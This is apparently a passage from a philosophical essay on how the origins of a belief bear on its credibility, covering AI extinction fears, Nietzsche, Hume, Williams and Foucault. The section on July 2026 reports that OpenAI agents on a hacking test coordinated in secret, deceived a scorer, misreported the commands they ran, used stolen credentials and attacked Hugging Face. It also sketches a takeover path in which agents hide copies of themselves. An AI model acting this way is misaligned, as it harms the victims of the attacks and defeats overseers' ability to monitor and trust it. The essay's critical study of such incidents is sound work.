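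Religion also explains the hopes about AI much better than the fears. Maréchal finds the beliefs in uploaded minds, immortality and a posthuman successor the most bizarre, but none of them appears in Carlsmith's premises. Someone who rejects all of these beliefs can still ask whether companies will lose control of very capable software.

If a longing for the end of the world did produce the fear, the process would be off-track. Long lists of failed doomsday predictions seem to confirm this, though they are slightly misleading about extinction, since nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction. Farrell's point about timing shows that evidence from working systems did not first convince the early believers. But the checklist is about why people hold the belief now, and by 2026 they had working systems to look at.

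### The old story of the machine that rebels

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen writes that the fear of our own technology rising up to destroy us is "deeply coded into our culture", and cites the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. A closer parallel is Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot", in which artificial workers exterminate humanity. Because nearly everyone knows stories like this, the cultural explanation, unlike the other two, accounts for how easily the fear spreads among people who have never been religious or met a rationalist.

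Andreessen's own account gives a reason to think that the process is not completely unreliable. He presumes that such myths evolved to make people take the risks of new technology seriously, and he grants that fire can burn down cities. On this account, the myth works like an oversensitive smoke alarm. Suppose it goes off for 90 per cent of the technologies that turn out to be disastrous and 60 per cent of those that don't. Someone who gives a new technology a 0.1 chance of being disastrous should then raise that chance to about 0.14 when the alarm goes off, so the alarm is some evidence of danger, though very weak.

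Sceptics reply that alarm about new technology is nearly always unfounded. In a 2023 debate with Bengio, LeCun recalled that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people feared train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. All his examples are technologies that survived. People who want to illustrate needless panic leave out the warnings that proved right, such as those against airships or against food additives that turned out to cause cancer.

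The cultural explanation also fits the belief's content badly. In the old stories, the machine usually resents its makers. In the argument that worries Carlsmith, the machine has no grievance and pursues a goal that people gave it carelessly or by accident. Singal mentions the standard example, an imaginary system that turns the universe into paperclips without any ill will towards the people it uses as material. A critic could reply that this resembles a different story, such as "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an enchanted broom carries water until it floods the house. But folklore contains so many disasters that almost any warning could be matched to a story, including warnings that turned out to be right.

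### How rationalists have always talked

Newport's 2026 column in the *New York Times* offers the most precise explanation of the three. In its central sentence, which Singal quotes, Newport says that rationalists take it "for granted that A.I. capabilities will rapidly accelerate and completely transform the world". He adds that anyone who talks about AI differently seems uninformed to them. The mechanism he identifies is that people who dissent lose standing. He also offers a calmer comparison group outside the subculture: the Chinese government, Jensen Huang and American AI leaders with few links to rationalism.

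Some of the history supports him. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He can't have been reacting to evidence from systems like today's, so listeners learn little when he says similar things now.

Suppose, for illustration, that a listener has a credence of 0.3 that recent AI systems have given good grounds for alarm. A company leader steeped in rationalism would sound alarmed with a probability of 0.9 if those grounds existed and 0.85 if they didn't. Hearing the leader sound alarmed should raise the listener's credence only to about 0.31. Newport is therefore right that the public should not infer much from the tone of such people.

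His comparison group is less helpful. Huang has an obvious interest in calming fears about AI, and people who were already afraid of AI may have sought out the rationalists, just as Field's worried experts may have sought out the safety literature. Marks's remark about seniority is similarly ambiguous, because senior staff may be more worried either because they see more of the evidence or because they belong to an earlier, more rationalist group of hires.

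Newport also guesses, and says he is guessing, that the ideology led Altman and Amodei to concentrate on agents that work for days without supervision and have access to hacking tools. He thinks their companies could stop this work with almost no loss of projected revenue. Investors' expectations are a rival explanation for this focus. But if Newport is right, the ideology has made dangerous systems more likely. He does not find that comforting, and sceptics about superintelligence have no reason to.

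Newport's best argument against the extinction forecast, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, is that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. If he is right, Carlsmith's first premise is doubtful whether or not the people who believe it are rationalists. One of Newport's readers objected that leading models scored no more than 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in early 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Another replied that such benchmarks test well-contained knowledge, not raw intelligence. Even if the first reader is right about the scores, solving such a test is still a long way from having the abilities that Carlsmith lists.

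### Turing, Wiener and Good

Newport calls self-improving AI a "trope" that Silicon Valley futurists have been promoting since the 1960s. The best-known version from that decade came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician then working in the Oxford area. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

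Others had voiced parts of the worry earlier. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip our feeble powers, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that if we cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want. Turing and Good mainly anticipated Carlsmith's premise about possibility, and Wiener the one about alignment difficulty. None of them gave anything like Carlsmith's full six-step argument. All three wrote decades before the rationalist and effective altruist movements began, so those movements did not invent the worry.

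It is less clear that Turing, Wiener and Good reached the idea independently. Good had worked under Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park. Turing referred his audience to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel whose characters destroy their machines for fear of being overtaken by them. Wiener drew on fairy tales, and Good remarked that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. This history is a good reply to anyone who says that Californians made the idea up, but it gives some support to Andreessen's view that the idea came from stories. Still, all three also had technical reasons. Wiener, for example, pointed to a draughts program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it.

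The rationalists did not reach the idea independently either. Farrell says that they, the longtermists and the believers in a coming "Singularity" all took inspiration from the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay on the Singularity quotes Good. Yudkowsky's agreement with Good is therefore weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. People who cite Turing, Wiener and Good are also selecting the early experts who worried. Good complained that hardly anyone outside science fiction made his point, so most people who understood computers in 1965 were evidently not making it.

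Hinton and Bengio are better witnesses, since they changed their minds late and against their professional interests. Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer did. Bengio told a US Senate committee that July that he had shortened his estimate from decades or even centuries to a few years or decades. Both men were reacting to what publicly available systems could do.

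Suppose, in the earlier example, that a machine-learning researcher who had long been relaxed about AI had a 0.3 probability of becoming alarmed if there were good grounds for it and 0.05 if there weren't. His conversion should raise the listener's credence from 0.3 to 0.72, a much larger change than the company leader produced. But the listener must also count researchers who didn't convert. LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same systems and stayed calm. If his probability of staying calm was 0.7 given good grounds and 0.95 otherwise, her credence falls back to about 0.65.

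The conversions are also mostly evidence about Carlsmith's first premise. Seeing a chatbot reason can change an expert's view of how soon machines will match people, but it gives him little evidence about whether humanity could recover from losing control of them. Bengio cited Bostrom on recovery, so he depends partly on the tradition whose reliability is in question.

### What the agents did in July 2026

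Until recently, most of the evidence that AI systems pursue goals in unintended ways came from toy examples such as the tomato-watering agent. The attack on Hugging Face was much more serious. The fullest outside account of it is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

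On 8 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a string of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the assigned weakness. One agent with an impossible task started a message board inside a store of software packages that all the agents could reach. About 1,200 agents found it and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

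*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within about four hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating, so they tried to deceive the scorer. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

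The table shows how this affects Carlsmith's premises.

| Premise | What the attack adds | What still rests on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Agents planned, shared out work and hacked a real company over several days | Whether AI will beat the best humans at research, engineering and persuasion |
| Incentives | OpenAI was already running persistent agents on hacking tasks | Very little |
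| Alignment difficulty | A leading developer's agents cheated, recruited one another and disguised what they did | Whether better training will prevent this before deployment |
| Power-seeking | Agents used stolen credentials to get access that nobody had given them, because it helped with the task | Whether deployed systems will do a trillion dollars of damage |
| Disempowerment | Nothing direct | Nearly all of it |
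| Catastrophe | Nothing, because it is a value premise | Nothing, for the same reason |

The test conditions weaken the evidence about how difficult alignment is. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* points out that 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to exploit as intended, and that giving agents impossible tasks is a well-known way to make them cheat. Newport notes that ordinary coding agents have caused far less trouble. OpenAI scanned tens of millions of their interactions and found no high-severity incidents. The attack is therefore evidence of what such agents can do when OpenAI gives them hacking tools and an impossible goal, but much weaker evidence of how often agents misbehave in everyday use.

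It also counts against one part of the subcultural explanation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. If so, agents misbehave this way even at companies that rationalists did not found, and Altman's and Amodei's beliefs cannot be the whole cause.

### Whether a worried community sees confirmation everywhere

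A critic can reply that people who have expected a disaster for twenty years will see one in any incident. This reply has some merit. One of LessWrong's curators wrote of the attack that what people had observed "was already predicted long ago", then admitted to having had no detailed predictions of the agents' reasoning. Newport saw the same event as negligence, like releasing experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

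The reply is right about people's reactions, which are poor evidence when we could have predicted them. It is weaker against the facts they were reacting to. Singal points out that OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face, the victim, told it. The messages exist regardless of who reads them, and Newport does not dispute that the agents broke in.

The investigators' interpretations are more open to suspicion, since METR and Redwood belong to the AI safety community. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the METR investigator Ajeya Cotra (2026) lists five things she got wrong beforehand. She had assumed, for example, that a few agents had broken out separately and that they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. Her errors are some evidence that her expectations did not dictate her findings, but most of the surprises made the incident more alarming, and someone inclined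 to alarm may find such surprises easy to accept. Greenblatt's finding that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" is better evidence of fairness, because an alarmed investigator would not have wanted it.

Other pressures would have led the investigators to understate the danger. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and METR acknowledges that it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, mostly using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a small part in the attack. In one case, an agent failed to make clear that a deceptive act was malicious.

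Expectations matter much more for what people predict next. Cotra writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating of six months earlier. Nobody can measure that distance, because no takeover has happened. She describes how agents might hide copies of themselves inside an AI company, win over later, more capable models, and gradually gain control of the company and then of governments that depend on it. The report supports the early part of this story, since the agents did coordinate in secret. The later steps come from the kind of reasoning critics were already questioning before July.

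Readers can test whether someone treats incidents fairly. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.2 that AI will escape human control, and thinks an incident like this one has a 0.6 chance of happening in a given year if she is right and 0.3 if she is wrong. An incident should raise her credence to 0.33, and a year without one should lower it to about 0.13. Anyone whose credence rises after incidents but stays level in quiet years is not responding to evidence. Cotra expects agents to be able to set up a hidden deployment by about the end of February 2027, and warns that later groups of agents may cover their tracks better. A quiet year would then be weaker evidence against the risk, but it should still lower a person's credence a little. Newport faces a similar test, because he needs to be able to name something an agent could do that he would not attribute to its makers' negligence.

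## Genealogy that undermines and genealogy that supports: Nietzsche to Bernard Williams

People inherit values and concepts as well as beliefs. Nobody can check whether humility or justice is true the way they can check a forecast, but learning where such an idea came from can still change what people think of it. Friedrich Nietzsche made "genealogy" the usual word for this kind of history, and his own genealogies mostly make our values look worse. The British philosopher Bernard Williams later used the method to defend some of them.

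### How "bad" became "evil"

Nietzsche's main genealogical work is *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), also translated as *Genealogy of Morals*. In the preface he separates the question of under what conditions people invented the judgements "good" and "evil" from the question of whether those judgements have helped or hindered human well-being. The first essay addresses the first question.

*On the Genealogy of Morality* starts by attacking an earlier history of morals, in which people first praised unselfish acts because they benefited from them, then forgot the benefit and kept up the praise. Nietzsche asks how anyone could forget a benefit they experienced every day. He thinks Herbert Spencer's theory, in which people have always known that "good" means "useful", is also wrong but at least psychologically believable.

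Nietzsche's evidence comes from the history of words. He claims that in many languages the word for "good" grew out of a word for "noble", and the word for "bad" out of a word for "common". The German *schlecht* (bad) is the same word as *schlicht* (simple), and until about the Thirty Years War it could describe an ordinary man without insulting him. In Nietzsche's story, the nobles first called their own strength, health and happiness good, and called other people bad only as an afterthought.

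Priests then fell out with warriors. They hated the warriors but could not beat them by force, so they reversed the nobles' values. The poor, the sick and the powerless were now good, and the nobles were cruel, godless and damned. Nietzsche calls this the slaves' revolt in morality. He says it begins when *ressentiment* "turns creative and gives birth to values". *Ressentiment* is the resentment of people who cannot strike back and make up for it with imaginary revenge. For example, a tenant who doesn't dare to hit back when his landlord hits him might tell himself that he has chosen to forgive, that forgiving is a virtue, and that the landlord will burn in hell. Unlike the noble, who began by admiring himself, the tenant needs an enemy before he can call himself good.

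This is weak history. Nietzsche blames the revolt on the ancient Jews, with Christianity as their heir, and surrounds the story with speculation about fair-haired conquerors and dark-haired natives. He derives the Latin *bonus* (good) from a word for "warrior" based on one guess about an older spelling. Even if all his word histories were right, they would show that "good" once meant "noble", not that hatred changed its meaning. A debunker must first show that the causal story is true, and Nietzsche hasn't.

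### Refuting God and testing a medicine

Suppose that the story is true anyway. Nietzsche gave two accounts of what would follow, and they seem to conflict.

The first comes from Nietzsche, in *Daybreak* (1881). He writes that atheists used to refute the proofs of God's existence one at a time, and could never be sure that nobody would find a better one. Now people explain how the belief in God arose and became important, and a proof that there is no God "thereby becomes superfluous".

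The second comes from Nietzsche's *The Gay Science*, in a part he added in 1887, the year of the *Genealogy*. He complains about historians who expose people's foolish opinions about where their morality came from and think they have criticised the morality itself. He compares morality to a medicine, which can help a sick man whether or not the man has scientific ideas about it. Even if a morality grew out of an error, he writes, finding this out "would not as much as touch the problem of its value".

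The history of aspirin has a real example of what he means. In 1763 an English clergyman, Edward Stone, reported that willow bark relieved fevers. He had tried it partly because willows grow in damp places, where fevers were common, and he believed that remedies lie close to the causes of disease. His reasoning was bad, but the bark does contain a chemical related to aspirin.

The two passages are compatible because they are about different things. "God exists" is a claim, and explaining why people believe it can remove the support that their belief gave it. But Nietzsche overstates the effect, because the explanation only returns people to the credence they would have had without that support. Someone who would have started at 0.02 hardly needs a disproof, but someone who would have started at 0.5 because the order of nature impresses him still needs one.

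"Forgive those who hit you" is more like a prescription. To judge it, we need to know what happens to people who live by it, which we can't learn directly from the rule's history.

A third passage, in *Daybreak*, blurs this division. Nietzsche writes that he denies morality as he denies alchemy. Alchemists existed and acted on their premises, but the premises were false. So he does think moral judgements contain errors. But he adds that only a fool would deny that people should avoid many of the acts they call immoral, though "for other reasons than hitherto".

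### What the history is for

Scholars disagree about how Nietzsche meant his genealogy to damage morality. Brian Leiter, in a 2004 essay that groups Nietzsche with Marx and Freud, reads him as a debunker who explains moral beliefs by causes that give nobody a reason to think them true. On this reading, resentment is an off-track process. This fits the remark about alchemy but leaves out the question in Nietzsche's preface about human well-being.

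Other readers think his real target is the value of morality, meaning its effects on the people who live by it. Origin can still be useful evidence here because, as Leiter himself argued in an earlier book, where a morality came from is some indication of its likely effects. If a man first mixed a tonic to weaken his neighbours, it might still turn out to be good for you, but you would have reason to test it first.

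On a more modest reading, the history only prepares the way for criticism. In 1994 Raymond Geuss contrasted genealogy with pedigree. A family with a pedigree traces its title back to one honourable founder and inherits the founder's honour. A genealogist finds many unrelated beginnings, from which nobody inherits honour or disgrace. People learn from this that something they took for granted has a history and might have been different. Nietzsche says in the *Genealogy* that people lost sight of the slaves' revolt only because it succeeded. Michel Foucault also took up this side of Nietzsche's work.

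The modest reading fits best with what Nietzsche wrote in 1887. He says in *The Gay Science* that nobody has yet examined what morality is worth, and that the first step is to question it. The first essay gives a reason to take that step, but not the results of the examination.

A history can directly refute a belief about the past. Longworth (2021), in *Vindicating Reasons*, takes an example from the historian Eric Hobsbawm. A community in the Peruvian Andes has disputed the ownership of some pastures since the late sixteenth century, and in each generation the old men have taken boys up to see the lost boundaries. If an archive showed that the community had never owned the land, its belief that it had would be false. Similarly, some Christians believe that their morality is a gift from a loving God. If Nietzsche's account of its origin were true, they would be wrong about that, whatever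 the value of the morality itself.

### Why Hume thought justice was invented

The history of a value can also make people more confident in it. David Hume gave an example in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he asked why an honest man repays a loan to somebody he dislikes. "Because it is just" can't be the original reason, since there has to be something good about repaying loans before anyone can admire people for it. Self-interest often favours keeping the money, and so does kindness if the lender is a miser and the borrower has hungry children.

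Hume argues that people invented justice because goods are scarce and easy to take from others, and most people are generous mainly to their family and friends. Everyone is better off if everyone leaves other people's possessions alone. People can settle into this practice without a contract, just as two men can row a boat together without promising each other to do so. Later, people come to disapprove of theft even when they lose nothing by it, because they sympathise with the victims.

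In this story, justice has an unflattering origin as a truce between selfish people. But someone who hears the story has no reason to think less of justice, because she also has possessions that others could take and can see why she needs it.

### Finding a good informant

Edward Craig applied the same method to the concept of knowledge in 1990. Kusch and McKenna set out his argument in *The Genealogy of Relativism and Absolutism*. Craig imagines a small community of people who talk face to face and rely on one another for information. If one of them needs to know whether a tiger is coming, a man at the top of a tree is a better informant than a man asleep under it. The villagers need a way to pick out good informants, and Craig suggests that they would have a concept for this, which his readers call "protoknower".

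In the typical case, a protoknower about tigers is likely enough to be right for the inquirer's purposes, honest, able to convince her, within reach and understandable. He also has some feature by which she can pick him out, such as being up a tree. (Lay readers who want to know which AI forecaster to trust are mostly stuck on this last condition.)

Craig then explains how this concept would turn into ours. People start to recommend informants to others, whose needs may be more demanding than their own. An informant good enough for someone idly curious about tigers may not be good enough for someone about to send her children into the forest. As people recommend informants to more and more inquirers, they come to want informants who would satisfy even a very demanding inquirer, who won't accept a lucky guess. This explains why we say that a person who guessed right didn't know. Group life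 loosens the concept's link with informants, because people who act together stop caring whether each of them can get the information, as long as somebody can. They also begin to ask whether they themselves know something.

### Why people should care about the truth for its own sake

Craig assumes that his villagers are happy to share what they know. Bernard Williams drops this assumption in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He examines two virtues that a community needs in its informants. Accuracy is the disposition to take trouble to find out the truth, and Sincerity is the disposition to say what you believe.

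An example with invented numbers illustrates his problem. Ten villagers take turns climbing the tree to look for tigers. Each climb takes 3 units of effort, and the resulting warning is worth 1 unit to each of the ten. If everybody climbs once, each villager gets 10 units and spends 3, for a net gain of 7. A villager who skips her turn while the others climb gets 9 and spends nothing. Skipping leaves her 2 units better off whatever the others do, but if everybody skips, nobody gets any warnings.

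A village where people care about accuracy only when they benefit from it will therefore get very little of it. Williams's solution is that people have to value Accuracy and Sincerity for their own sake. If a villager would feel ashamed to skip her turn, and the shame would be worse for her than losing 2 units, she climbs. Kusch and McKenna explain that honour, disgrace and the respect of people she respects keep the practice going. Williams adds that every society needs these virtues in some form, but that real history has to explain the form they take in each.

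His argument, and others like it, go through the following steps:

1. People in any society have a certain need, such as the need for reliable information.
2. A practice meets that need.
3. The practice works only if people value it for itself, and don't drop it whenever it is inconvenient.
4. People who learn all this can go on valuing it.

The fourth step requires that a practice survive knowledge of its own origin. Truthfulness passes this test, because a villager who learns that her dislike of lying keeps the tiger warnings coming has no reason to start lying, and holding the value has not given her any false beliefs. A believer in humility who accepted Nietzsche's story would be in a worse position, because she would learn that her love of the meek began as a wish to see the strong suffer, which her own morality condemns. She could still look for other reasons to be humble, as Nietzsche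 allowed, but she could not be pleased with the history.

Passing the test is not enough, because Nietzsche's nobles would pass it easily. A noble who learned that "good" began as a compliment to his own class would probably be pleased. The first step has to rule him out. Everyone needs information, but only the nobles have the wish to feel superior, and their commoners have no reason to honour it.

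Williams also used "vindicatory" in a more demanding sense, for the history of a change of mind. In an essay of 2000, which Longworth quotes, he calls such a history vindicatory if people on both sides of the change have reason to see it as an improvement. He thinks the history of liberalism doesn't meet this standard, because the defenders of the old monarchies shared too few aims with the liberals for either side to win an argument, so the liberals won in some other way. Longworth points out that this doesn't make liberalism worse than a view that meets the standard, because some reasons may be visible only to people who already hold a view. Someone whose parents forced her to learn the cello can end up with excellent reasons to play it, though none of them would have moved her at six.

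### Queloz on what ideas are for

Queloz (2021), in *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, argues that Hume, Craig, Williams and even Nietzsche in some moods belong to one tradition, whose method he calls pragmatic genealogy. A pragmatic genealogist tells a story, part fiction and part history, to work out what an idea does for the people who use it. Queloz compares this with an archaeologist trying to work out the purpose of a mysterious object by imagining the lives of its owners. The story may show that an idea serves an interest we would rather not serve. He mentions Rousseau's account of inequality as an example of a critical story that also begins in a state of nature.

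Queloz rejects the obvious objection that using a genealogy to support an idea commits the genetic fallacy. He replies that the genealogist draws a conclusion from the need that the idea meets, not from the mere fact that the idea began in a certain way. If we still have the need, we have a reason to keep the idea, and we would have that reason even if nobody had told us where the idea came from.

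The genealogist now has to show that the need has lasted, because an idea can outlive its use. Codes of honour that required a man to avenge insults may have protected herdsmen who lived far from any court, but their descendants in a city with a police force can't defend duelling on the same grounds. Queloz thinks a state-of-nature story avoids this problem if it describes needs that people still have.

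### Made-up histories and useful falsehoods

Craig's village is hypothetical. According to Kusch and McKenna, he later stressed that the state of nature is a kind of situation that occurs in every society, including ours, rather than a period like the Pleistocene. A tourist asking a stranger the way to the station is an example. The village is then a simplified model of such situations, like the frictionless surfaces in a physics textbook.

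The reply works, but it limits what the model can explain. If the village is a model of the present, it shows why people like us would want a concept like knowledge, but not how we got ours. Kusch and McKenna also ask why marking out good informants should count as the core of the concept if we use it for other purposes too. *Homo erectus* came before *Homo sapiens*, but it is not the essence of *Homo sapiens*. To find out what our concept actually does, and whether it has acquired less respectable uses over time, we have to study its real history.

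The other objection, which Nietzsche raised himself, is that a useful idea may be false. In *Daybreak* he mocks people who conclude that God exists because they could not bear life without him. In *The Gay Science* he suspects that humans "know" only as much as is useful to the herd, and that what we call useful may be the "fatal stupidity of which we some day will perish".

Queloz can answer that a concept is neither true nor false. His kind of story defends our having the concept of knowledge but leaves open whether the man in the tree knows anything about tigers. That is right, but it limits how much the story can support, because a concept's usefulness doesn't settle whether any particular application of it is true.

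In some cases, though, usefulness and truth go together. If the villagers trust the wrong people about where the tigers are, they get eaten, so a practice of picking out good informants can't stay useful for long unless it is fairly accurate. A belief in a happy afterlife, by contrast, comforts people equally well whether or not there is one.

### Two histories of existential risk

The AI extinction argument relies on forecasts and on the concept of an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both kinds of genealogy can be applied to that concept.

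A vindicatory account of the concept of existential risk starts from how people normally deal with danger. They build ships, some sink, and the survivors write better rules. This fails for any disaster that leaves no survivors, or none who are free to change course. People didn't need a word for such disasters until human inventions could cause one. In 1955, after the hydrogen bomb was developed, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned that a war might end the human race. "Existential risk" marks out the dangers that people have to prevent the first time, as "knower" marks out the people worth asking. Anyone who learns this history can go on using the concept, because she has the same need for it.

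A subversive account starts from the word "potential" in Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Bostrom was a transhumanist when he laid out the concept in 2002, and one of his four classes of existential risk was the "crunch", in which human life continues but people never develop into posthuman beings. This class includes the "dysgenic pressures" that his critics quote, as well as a world government that stops technological progress. On this account, the concept began as a fear that the transhumanist hope would be disappointed, and it gained its authority by putting that disappointment in the same category as everybody's death. Someone who never wanted to become posthuman may feel, on learning this, that she has been worrying about another person's dream. Nietzsche questioned a similar definition. When moralists of his time said that the goal was "the preservation and advancement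 of mankind", he asked what they wanted to preserve and what they wanted to advance towards. He pointed out that the longest possible existence and the most rational possible existence would call for quite different policies.

Both accounts contain true history, so more facts about 1955 or 2002 will not decide between them. Evidence of how people use the concept now would help more. If they apply it mainly to dangers that would kill everyone or leave survivors unable to recover, and would drop a threat that matters only to people who want a posthuman future, then the need explains the concept and the dream is left over from its history. If stalled technological progress still ranks with extinction in their writing and their budgets, the subversive account is the better one.

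We can also remove the suspect part and see what is left. The AI extinction argument loses little, because Carlsmith's fifth premise is about extinction and the permanent loss of control, and people who have lost control for good cannot learn from the mistake, whatever they hoped to become. The argument that delaying advanced AI is itself an existential risk loses much more, because it depends on how much the delay would harm a future that only some people want.

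## Foucault on power and knowledge, and readings of AI risk that follow him

In Nietzsche's history of morality, resentful priests invert the warriors' values. The French philosopher Michel Foucault admired Nietzsche's method but distrusted such simple stories. His essay *Nietzsche, Genealogy, History* (Foucault 1977, first published in French in 1971) contrasts genealogy with the search for an origin. Foucault thinks people who search for the origin of liberty or science will find accidents and quarrels, although they expect to find its true nature before later events spoiled it. He repeats Nietzsche's suggestion that the precise methods of science came partly from scholars' hatred of one another.

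On this account, a genealogist studies descent and emergence. Tracing a thing's descent means finding the many unconnected events and mistakes that happened to combine in it. Studying its emergence means finding the struggle in which it appeared, or in which somebody took it over for a new purpose. People have used punishment to take revenge, compensate victims and frighten onlookers, so its present purpose does not explain why it began. Saar (2002), in *Genealogy and Subjectivity*, calls this kind of history "denaturalizing" because it treats what people had taken for a fact of nature as a product of history.

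Gebru and Torres's history of AI is not a genealogy in Foucault's sense. He says a genealogist does not have to show that the past "continues secretly to animate the present", which is roughly what they try to show about eugenics. A history of AI safety on his model would trace the field to more sources, including Good's codebreaking colleagues, science fiction and researchers who came to the subject from outside. It would also look for cases where a group took over an existing method for a new purpose. For example, effective altruists used arithmetic to compare charities that hand out things like bed nets, and longtermists used similar arithmetic to argue for preventing extinction. This history gives readers a reason to check whether a method that works when researchers can count deaths still works when nobody can.

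### The prisoner and his file

Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* (1975) is a history of how prison replaced public torture and execution. It is also his best illustration of power-knowledge, the thesis that exercising power and producing knowledge depend on each other.

Foucault's (1977) chapter *The Means of Correct Training* discusses examinations, including those in French hospitals. In the seventeenth century, a doctor came in from outside and had little to do with running the hospital. By the late eighteenth century, hospitals had resident doctors, long daily visits and detailed registers. The doctors gained authority over the religious staff. Seeing the same patients every day also let them compare cases, follow how diseases developed and study which treatments worked. Foucault counts this as one of the conditions for the progress of medicine. In this case, power over patients helped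 to produce better knowledge.

Prisons used similar techniques with a more doubtful result. In a later chapter, *Complete and Austere Institutions*, Foucault begins by noting that a court convicts someone for an act, but the prison is supposed to reform the person. Its staff therefore wanted to know about his upbringing, temperament and habits. In 1841 the French authorities made every prison keep a uniform report on each inmate, with observations by the governor or head warder, the chaplain and the instructor. Five years later the reformer Bonneville proposed letting administrators, with a court's approval, release a reformed convict on licence and bring him back on the slightest well-founded complaint. Under this scheme, the staff's opinion of a man's character would have helped decide how long he stayed in prison.

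Experts also sorted prisoners into types. A doctor called Ferrus wanted to isolate clever but perverted men, educate weak and passive ones, and keep incapable ones in small supervised groups. Foucault calls the person these experts described the delinquent. A delinquent differs from an offender in that his whole life, not just his crime, marks him as dangerous. The delinquent gave criminology something to study and so made it possible. Foucault thinks that the delinquent and the methods for dealing with him appeared together. He rejects the view that scientists discovered the delinquent and prisons then applied their findings.

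The files could still be accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 released men whose files call them dangerous commit new crimes, compared with 30 of 100 others. The chaplain may have been a good judge of character. Or employers who saw the files may have refused to hire the men, who then stole to live. A forecast that 60 would reoffend is correct either way, but if employers' refusals caused the difference, the prison helped create the danger it claims to have measured. Foucault's history is a reason to suspect this. Testing it would require keeping the files from some employers and counting again.

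### Regimes of truth and the making of problems

In the interview *Truth and Power* (1977), Foucault says that each society has its "regime of truth", which includes the kinds of statement that people accept as true, the procedures they use to tell true from false, and the status of those whose job is to decide. For example, a court applies such a regime when it hears evidence from a radiologist but not from a clairvoyant.

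Foucault also says in the interview that "truth is already power". He explains that by "truth" he means the rules for separating true from false and the power that people attach to what passes as true, not the truths that are there to be discovered. So the remark does not commit him to the view that there are no facts.

Foucault did not equate knowledge with power. In a 1983 interview with Gérard Raulet, he said he laughed when people attributed to him the thesis that knowledge is power, because if the two were identical he would have had no need to study how they are related. He also did not infer that a science is false because it has ties to power. In *Truth and Power*, he said that medicine has a much more solid scientific basis than psychiatry, although social institutions shape both.

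In the same interview, Foucault describes the atomic scientists, above all Robert Oppenheimer, as a new kind of public figure. They spoke from specialised knowledge, but about a threat to the whole human race. He calls it a "dangerous error" to discount such people politically because they serve the state or capital. He grants that they often do, but says this shows how strategic their position is.

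Problematisation is Foucault's word for the process by which something becomes a problem that people think they must study and manage. People have always been born and died, but on Foucault's account governments began to treat birth rates, public health and housing as problems of administration in the eighteenth century. In *How We Behave*, a 1983 interview in Vanity Fair, he says he wants to write a "genealogy of problems", not a history of solutions. A problem can have such a history and still be real. Cholera, for example, killed people before any official kept statistics about it.

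### The objections of Habermas and Fraser

Jürgen Habermas, in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), accused Foucault of reducing the validity of a claim to the power it exerts. If that reduction were right, Foucault's own histories would be just another move in a struggle, and nobody would have a reason to believe them. Nancy Fraser had already argued in 1981 that Foucault relies on norms he does not state. He writes about domination in a way that invites readers to resist it, and she asked why they should prefer struggle to submission when he has set aside the ideas of legitimacy and right that would explain it.

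The 1971 essay gives Habermas some support. In it, Foucault follows Nietzsche in calling truth a kind of error that nobody can refute because history has hardened it. He also asks what knowledge could withstand a genealogy of the scholar, whose forefathers were clerks and lawyers. Plenty could, since a historian can get a date right whatever his father did. Habermas's objection works less well against the later interview, where Foucault separates the rules for accepting statements from the truths themselves. Readers can also check Foucault's own histories in the archives, for example to see whether the French authorities made the prison reports compulsory in 1841.

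Fraser's objection is harder to answer. Foucault says in the Vanity Fair interview that his point is "not that everything is bad, but that everything is dangerous", and that we therefore always have something to do. This explains why he criticised prison reformers as well as torturers without wanting torture back. But he thought that people must decide every day which danger is the main one, and he gave no standard for deciding. People who worry about extinction from AI and people who worry about its current harms disagree about which danger is the main one.

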